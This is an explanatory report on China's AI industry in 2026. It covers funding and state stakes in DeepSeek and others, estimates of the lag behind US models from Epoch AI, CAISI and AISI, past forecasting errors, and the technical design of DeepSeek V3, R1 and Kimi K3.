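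In all these results, models do engineering work inside a process that people direct, and no model decides what to research. In November, Tang still called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026).

### What the internet groups spend

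The largest sums come from internet groups that can pay for AI out of their other businesses. ByteDance wants to raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion and has arranged a $29.6 billion syndicated loan to help, according to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site. The Financial Times put ByteDance's 2025 capital spending at about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion). Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 176 per cent from a year earlier. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. It has since decided to sell HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares, its first such sale since listing, and put all the proceeds into AI infrastructure.

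American spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. ByteDance's maximum would be about a tenth of the 2026 total. Tencent would spend roughly $32 billion over four quarters at its latest rate.

These totals do not separate frontier research from serving customers. Daily use of ByteDance's Doubao models rose from 63 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to 180 trillion in June 2026, so much of the company's new capacity must be for customers. Lin said at AGI-Next that meeting delivery commitments already used most of his team's computing power.

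### Who pays for the start-ups

The start-ups have no such businesses and depend on investors. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised well under $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's September fundraising was much larger, and it reserved about $3 billion of that money for self-improvement. That is 14 times the $216 million of research computing it disclosed at its listing, though it may spend the money over several years. It is also less than the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 alone.

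DeepSeek raised more, in two rounds. The first, in June, brought in about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The second brought in 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan, or about $90 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the new investors appeared in the company registry in November. The largest were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, at 10 billion yuan each. The two rounds total about $23 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

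DeepSeek plans to use some of its money for a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's top accelerators, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Moonshot has closed a funding round at a $50 billion valuation and now plans to list in early 2027.

### How much of DeepSeek does the state own?

Liang told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", but the national AI industry investment fund then put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first round. It was the only outside investor to buy shares in the company directly and keep its voting rights. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and leave their money there for five years.

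DeepSeek was "partially state-owned", as Graylin said in July, but the state's stake was tiny. At the first round's valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, 980 million yuan bought less than 0.3 per cent of the company.

State-linked investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's second round, up from 2 per cent in the first, according to The Information's figures as relayed in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They include the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. The vehicle that holds the second-round investors' shares owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so the state-linked investors' stake would be a little under 5 per cent. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports only that the state's share of the round was above a fifth, which would make the stake at least 3.5 per cent. These state-linked investors have no votes either, and some state investors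 stayed out because they would not accept the structure.

Formally, then, Liang remains in charge. His stake fell from 81.65 per cent in June to 67.4 per cent in November, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. But voting rights are a poor measure of the state's influence over a Chinese company, because the government can also use regulation, procurement and access to chips. Graylin argues that DeepSeek's valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and on expected long-term state support. If he is right, the state contributes more to DeepSeek's finances than its stake suggests, because private investors will pay more if they expect the state to support the company.

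### Revenue from abroad

Customers pay for very little of this so far. Graylin found that text models and general assistants, unlike video generation, earn little in China, and that demand from abroad now drives the industry's growth. Yao had given part of the reason at AGI-Next, saying that US companies are more willing to pay for software that makes their staff productive.

Foreign use is large. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek handled 35.1 per cent of the tokens processed by the 20 most-used models in the week to 12 October 2026. An index put the Chinese share among the top 50 models at about 69 per cent in late October. Customers still spent more on American models, as OhmyNews acknowledges. Price explains much of the difference. The Decoder calculated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about one thirty-fifth as much per output token as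 OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers on OpenRouter also choose models individually and may care more about price than large companies do.

Liang spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. Even at $500 million a year, those sales would take more than 40 years to match the total from DeepSeek's two funding rounds.

State funding can also conflict with foreign sales. Graylin reports that central and local governments are both seeking shares in start-ups, but that companies planning to expand overseas often resist because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. Strict limits would reduce the companies' fastest-growing revenue, although the laboratory leaders Graylin met said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing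 their models' weights.

### Does the spending match the words?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the company and sold shares on terms that stop most investors from forcing him to chase revenue. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* describes some investments outside DeepSeek's main research, including a 2 per cent stake in the robot maker Unitree and a seed round in another robotics company. That seed round is worth only tens of millions of dollars, and Liang told investors that he expected AGI research to lead to robots eventually.

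Zhipu's commitment is more recent. The 60 per cent earmark is better evidence than Tang's memo, because it appeared in a company announcement and commits a specific sum to the aim. But much of what Zhipu plans under "self-improvement", such as faster software and automatic checks for training tasks, would also make commercial sense. The evidence for Alibaba and Tencent is mixed, because their spending is rising quickly but would look much the same if they only wanted to sell more cloud services and assistants.

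There are good reasons to suspect that talk of AGI helps share prices. Liang told investors that model companies would not make windfall profits, because there were too many of them and their products were too similar. The release of DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash in September pushed down the shares of MiniMax and Zhipu. Investors who expect years of price competition have little reason to value DeepSeek at about $90 billion, or some 180 times its annual sales of $500 million, unless they also see a prospect of AGI or expect state support. The timing at Zhipu also fits, since it announced its turn to AGI in July and raised its 33.5 billion yuan in September.

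Recruitment is also a likely motive. Alibaba and ByteDance have both hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind, and Yao's talk of a long-term AGI organisation would appeal to people like them. According to *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026), DeepSeek's firmest condition for investors in its first round was a promise not to poach its staff. DeepSeek also tries to leave its researchers at least half their working time for projects they choose. Recruiting this way gives a company some reason to be sincere about pursuing AGI, because researchers who came to work on it can leave if the company turns to selling chatbots.

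Public shareholders could change the balance between research and revenue. DeepSeek is preparing to list, possibly in 2027, on Shanghai's STAR Market, which accepts companies that do not yet make a profit. When an investor asked how he would reconcile AGI research with the demands of the capital markets, Liang answered that DeepSeek could do both. Money was easy to raise when he said this, but on 20 November worries about the AI boom pushed the US S&P 500 share index into a correction. If investors become less patient before DeepSeek and Moonshot list, both companies may have to show more revenue or accept less money for research.

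## How far behind the American models are the Chinese ones?

In late November 2026, the best Chinese models were probably six to eight months behind the best American models on public sale, averaged across many abilities. Chinese models almost match American ones in school mathematics contests but are far behind in hacking. Estimates from the second half of the year range from three to nine months, partly because people measure the gap differently.

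### Two ways to measure the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. Epoch fixed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

One way to turn scores into months is to find when the leading American model was last at the best Chinese model's score. The other is to divide the gap in points by the rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. At about 15 points a year, a Chinese model that is 6 points behind is 6/15 of a year behind, or about 5 months.

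These methods can give quite different answers for the same models, as Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries shows. In mid-November 2025 the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The leading American model had last been that low in April 2025, just before OpenAI released o3, so matching dates gave a lag of seven months. But the leading American model in mid-November, GPT-5 Pro, was only 5 points ahead, and dividing that gap by a rate of 15 points a year gave a lag of four months. On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. The gap grew to almost 9 points, so dividing now gave seven months too, even though the best Chinese model had not changed.

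In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, so the choice of method can also change an estimate of the average gap by two months or more.

The scores are also uncertain. Qwen3-235B, another Alibaba model from 2025, scored almost exactly the same as Qwen3-Max, with an uncertainty range of 141.9 to 148.4. That range equals about five months of progress, so the scores are not precise enough to give the lag to the nearest month.

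### What the government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls and gives them the same tasks as American ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated it was about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own published results, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

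CAISI adapted its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimates each model's ability by fitting this formula to all the results, with equal weight given to five fields. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On this scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

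The eight-month gap can't easily be explained by an American agency choosing tests that make Chinese models look bad. CAISI committed itself to its tests before it had the results, and it could reproduce DeepSeek's own figure on a public science test. Some of its findings also favour DeepSeek. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek was behind on cost as well as performance, but CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

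The newest full evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), puts Zhipu's June model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall figure hides large differences between tests:

| Test (scores in per cent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
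| School contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Software repairs, public test (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 75 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private test (PortBench) | 44 | 42 | 80 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32 | 39 | 71 |

The mathematics results are a poor measure of the gap because every model is close to full marks, and a harder test might separate them. PortBench is more informative because CAISI built it and has not published it, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. The best American score on it is almost twice the Chinese scores. V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, most of which ARC Prize keeps private. It solved 46 per cent, against 79 per cent for GPT-5.5.

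Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag when it compared open-weight and closed models on hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, on which GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month estimate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours and in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

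Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's new flagship, on a small set of hacking tasks and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the American leaders (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished six and seven times. On 41 real weaknesses in Google's browser engine, K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, which the leading models did about 20 times.

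The lag in months and the gap in ability can move in opposite directions. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the separate tasks because it matched a model from just before those jumps. Until a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, nobody can say how many months Chinese developers will take to make the same jump.

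### Why the estimates disagree

Many published figures measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but readers take them as measures of how far China lags behind the US. The two lags are mostly similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. They can differ, though, because OpenAI and the French company Mistral also publish open-weight models, and Alibaba sells its largest Qwen 4 model only as a service. Moonshot released its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October but did not publish the weights until some time later. In the meantime, the model shortened the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag.

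The average lag also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models covers 2023 to 2025, which includes the slow start, when Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4. The shortest lag in those years was four months. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, but that figure was for open-weight models rather than Chinese models, so the two estimates don't conflict.

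Developers can also prepare their models for public tests and choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those results look close to parity, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because its scores all come from the maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than the American models do on similar tests. He guesses that K3 is six months behind, and at least four.

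CAISI found one clear gap between a developer's public claim and a private test result. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, a private test, it scored 42 per cent, against 60 per cent for the older Opus 4.6. American developers also have good reason to prepare for public tests, but in CAISI's results the Chinese models' scores fall further when the test is private.

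All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, for example, uses only publicly released models on both sides. If an American company is already using a stronger model for its own research, the true lag is longer than the public one. Chinese companies also hold models back, and Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. The public lag is what matters to customers, but the private lag matters more in a race where companies use models to help build the next ones, and outsiders can't measure it.

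Finally, results depend on the prompts and tools the tester allows. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommended, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Tools can make a bigger difference. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, and a model that may search the web can look up facts it never learned, so its score partly measures how well it searches. The score of DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash with tools therefore isn't comparable with an American model's score without them.

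### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

Two estimates of the gap in the autumn differ. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, on a scale called the Progress Index. The 93 days are best read as a lower limit, since that model may not have been the best American one. Epoch AI's estimate is for GLM-5.3, which was no longer the best Chinese model once K3.1 Pro was out.

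Set in the order of the Chinese releases, the estimates look like this:

| Chinese model | What the estimate covers | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight leaders, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 | CAISI |
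| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Overall, one analyst's judgement | 4 or more, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| GLM-5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | Overall | 6 to 7 | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress Index | 3 | EconoTimes |

The gap narrowed up to the summer of 2026. CAISI's overall estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, and AISI's range for hacking also fell. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty, but the two institutes used different tests and both found that the gap had narrowed.

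The most quoted evidence for the months since then is the Intelligence Index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. On an earlier version of the index, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. New American models then pulled ahead. K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out and ranked fourth in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports the company's view that publishing K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. In late November, Tom's Hardware listed K3.1 Pro at 47 points and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65.

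The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 3 points to 18 in about a month. Part of the increase was real, because Anthropic had released a stronger model. But K3.1 Pro's score also fell by 8 points, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method between the two measurements. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, it rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test. The lower score may therefore be more accurate, though the drop could also come from a different mix of tasks. The 18 points can't yet be converted into months or years, because the rebuilt index doesn't have the year of history needed to calculate a yearly rate of improvement. EconoTimes put the gap at only 11 to 12 points in December, but the 18-point figure from Tom's Hardware is easier to check because the article names both models and both scores.

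The rankings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, avoid the change of method, at least in the voting. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building web pages. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that by the third week of November K3 had dropped to 22nd in that ranking, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, was ninth. K3 dropped because newer models, most of them American, had overtaken it, not because it had become worse at building web pages.

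In the general ranking K3 was also 22nd, the highest Chinese entry, but its gap to the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was small. By the usual formula for such ratings, a deficit of 39 points means that voters would prefer the leader only about 56 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was eighth, so matching dates on this ranking would give a lag of over nine months. However, the votes measure taste more than ability. The ranking places K3 above K3.1 Pro, which is the stronger model on nearly any test of ability.

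The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE also shows a gap. In its November edition, Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6, K3.1 Pro 61.5 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 59.0, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026).

Together, these results suggest that the gap widened again in the autumn, though it is unclear by how much. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap will reach nine months if American companies stop others from distilling their models.

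The size of the gap also depends on the task, and the evidence that it is narrowing is strongest for familiar kinds of coding and office work. 佘 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. PYMNTS reports that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Each result comes from a single test, and the PortBench results suggest that they may not carry over to unfamiliar programming work.

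In hacking, the lag in months shrank until June, but K3 did not close the gap in ability left by the American models' jump in April. Reliability is another weak point for the Chinese models. On SuperCLUE's test of how well models avoid inventing facts, K3.1 Pro scored 67.8, ahead of its Chinese rivals but behind Gemini 4 Argon at 83.2. For a hospital or a bank that wants to use a model without checking every answer, this gap may matter more than several months of progress in mathematics.

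## Why did forecasts of Chinese progress go wrong?

Since 2017, prominent forecasters have said that China would soon lead the world in AI, then that it was years behind, and then that it had caught up. None of these forecasts fits the present lag of six to eight months. Some forecasters relied too much on chip counts, and others on the latest impressive model.

### The record

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has erred in both directions. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) reports that in November 2017 he expected China to overtake the United States before long. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reports a more careful forecast, that China would lead unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research.

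By May 2024 Eric Schmidt had reversed his view. After visiting China, he said in an interview carried on his website that the country was "two to three years behind". He told Bloomberg that in his world such a lead was "an eternity", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Other people who knew the field well gave similar figures, including Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who put the lag at about two years in 2024.

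Schmidt then withdrew his estimate in another Bloomberg interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. "I'm now wrong," he said, because Chinese companies had just released models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones. In November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (2024). A year later he doubted that China could raise enough money to lead, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

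The American chip controls of October 2022 also came with a forecast, rarely quantified, that Chinese developers would stay well behind because they had fewer advanced chips. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis was still making a strong version of this argument, writing that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (Shen, 2026) quotes his report, "China has caught up in frontier AI".

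| Date | Forecast or estimate | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: China will overtake the US before long | American models still led nine years later | Overestimated China |
| August 2020 | Schmidt: China will lead unless the US spends billions more | American companies spent far more than that | Cannot be scored |
| October 2022 | Chip controls will keep China well behind | The lag shrank, but the American lead survived | Partly right |
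| 2023 and 2024 | Toner, Xiao and Ding; Schmidt; Tsai: China is two or three years behind | Chinese developers passed GPT-4 after 14 months, and the average lag for 2023 to 2025 was seven months | Underestimated China |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: the US trails China | American models still led | Overestimated China |
| July 2026 | SemiAnalysis: China is too short of compute to truly reach the frontier | Kimi K3 came close within days but did not lead | Right only on a strict reading |
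| July 2026 | Fedasiuk: the gap is a matter of weeks | The lag was probably six to eight months in late November | Overestimated China |

Estimates that China was two or three years behind described the gap at the time, and they became forecasts when readers assumed it would last. The figure was defensible for 2023. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding says Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. But the figure was out of date by May 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a lag of 14 months means that Chinese models were passing it at about the time Schmidt's website carried the estimate of two to three years.

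Ding has the better record over the whole period. In 2019, when conventional wisdom held that China was close to leading the world in AI, he said people were exaggerating its abilities (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). He was right about that, although the later estimate in *Foreign Affairs* did not hold for long.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 was a strong general model with a very low reported training cost. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 to work through hard problems in long written steps, as OpenAI's o1 had done a few months earlier.

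V3 saves computation with a design called a mixture of experts. In a "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), 58 of V3's 61 layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that always runs. At each of these layers, the model scores how well the token matches each of the 256 experts, runs only the eight best matches and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so any specialisation develops during training.

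As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model, uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model still did better on most tasks. It scored 62 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 49 per cent for Llama 3.1. The design reduces computation but not memory use, since the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

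The main difficulty with this design is that a few experts can be used too often. The chips that hold them are then overloaded while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Earlier developers usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the software lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The bonus affects which experts the model selects but not the weight given to their outputs. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on school mathematics word problems from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent.

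DeepSeek also had to work around the limits of its chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 export rules. This was a problem because a mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

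The famous cost figure follows from numbers in the same report. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and there were 14.8 trillion tokens:

- Pre-training: 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- Teaching the model to handle long documents: 119,000 GPU-hours
- Post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours
- Total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million

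This figure is plausible, though it may look too low. Pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Over 2,664,000 GPU-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or roughly a third of the H800's peak at ordinary precision. A well-run cluster can reach that rate, and 8-bit arithmetic makes it easier.

The $5.6 million excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said at the time, earlier research and trial runs. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. Buying the cluster's 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. If final runs made up the same share of research computing as at MiniMax and Z.ai, 23 and 12 per cent, the chip time for all of DeepSeek's research would have cost between $24 million and $46 million.

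### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without worked examples from people. The developers trained it on problems whose answers a simple program could check, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running code against tests. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

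For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training method then scored each attempt relative to the group:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts earn the reward of 1 for a correct answer and the rest earn 0, the average for this reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, so the problems have to be near the limit of its ability.

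During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added more training on general tasks such as writing.

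R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8 per cent on AIME against o1's 79.2. It was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and further behind on a test of short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0). None of these scores came from an independent tester. DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

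The extra training was cheap. R1-Zero, the data for R1 and R1 itself together took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. That is about 5 per cent of what V3 took. The figure again excludes earlier experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model. Once o1 had shown that adding reasoning was possible, a company that already had a good base model could do it for very little money.

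### Was DeepSeek really a surprise?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the expected trend. Better methods make it cheaper every year to reach a given level of ability. If the cost falls by a factor of four a year, for example, a developer can match a $30 million model for $7.5 million a year later. On this view, anyone following the trend should have expected a cheap model about as good as somewhat older American ones.

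The technical history partly supports him. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, that the Mixtral language model was using one by January 2024, and that DeepSeek published a paper on its own version the same month. V3's design was therefore not a sudden development, though the paper notes that this is easier to see in hindsight. DeepSeek had also tested the main parts of the design in its previous model, V2. Schmidt had already changed his mind about China because of other Chinese models.

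But the cost curve only predicts that somebody will build a cheaper model. It doesn't predict that the company will be Chinese or will use chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, which is what people had got wrong. Amodei also had an interest, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports tighter chip controls. His argument is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had overturned the economics of AI, but it doesn't justify the estimates of two or three years.

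### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a company of roughly 300 people, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4 and, as scaling01 notes, the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. It also uses a smaller share of its experts at a time than DeepSeek's V3 did, with 16 of 896 active, or 1.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for V3.

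Moonshot said that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, its flagship of a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* describes two of the changes, both meant to help information persist across the model's layers. Outsiders can't easily check the 2.5 figure.

K3 placed at or near the top in its first outside tests. It came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, according to the newsletter Interconnects. It ranked first on Arena for building web pages. In Arena's general ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

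K3 was less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models because it used a lot of tokens. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost per task at $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. The British and American government testers, who tested only hacking ability, found K3 well behind the leading American models.

Much of the early coverage went further than these results. The day after the release, Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the gap at "zero months, zero weeks". Others were more careful. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought K3 did as well in coding sessions as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it at least three and a half months behind. Interconnects put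 the gap at three to five months, and Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months.

Investors reacted to K3 by selling shares in its Chinese rivals. Zhipu's shares fell 28 per cent in a day, MiniMax's 16 per cent and Alibaba's 4 per cent, according to the Ukrainian magazine Kompyuternoye Obozreniye. Demand exceeded what Moonshot could handle, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" is consistent with Artificial Analysis' index, where K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and lost only to the newest American models. On that index, the leading American model was at K3's level only weeks earlier. But he published two days after the announcement, before outsiders could run the weights, and public tests tend to overstate Chinese models' abilities more than private ones do.

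By November the claim looked much less plausible. K3 had fallen far down Arena's web-page ranking, and even its successor, K3.1 Pro, was well behind the American leader on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index. K3 had narrowed the gap for a time, but the next American releases widened it again.

### Where the reasoning failed

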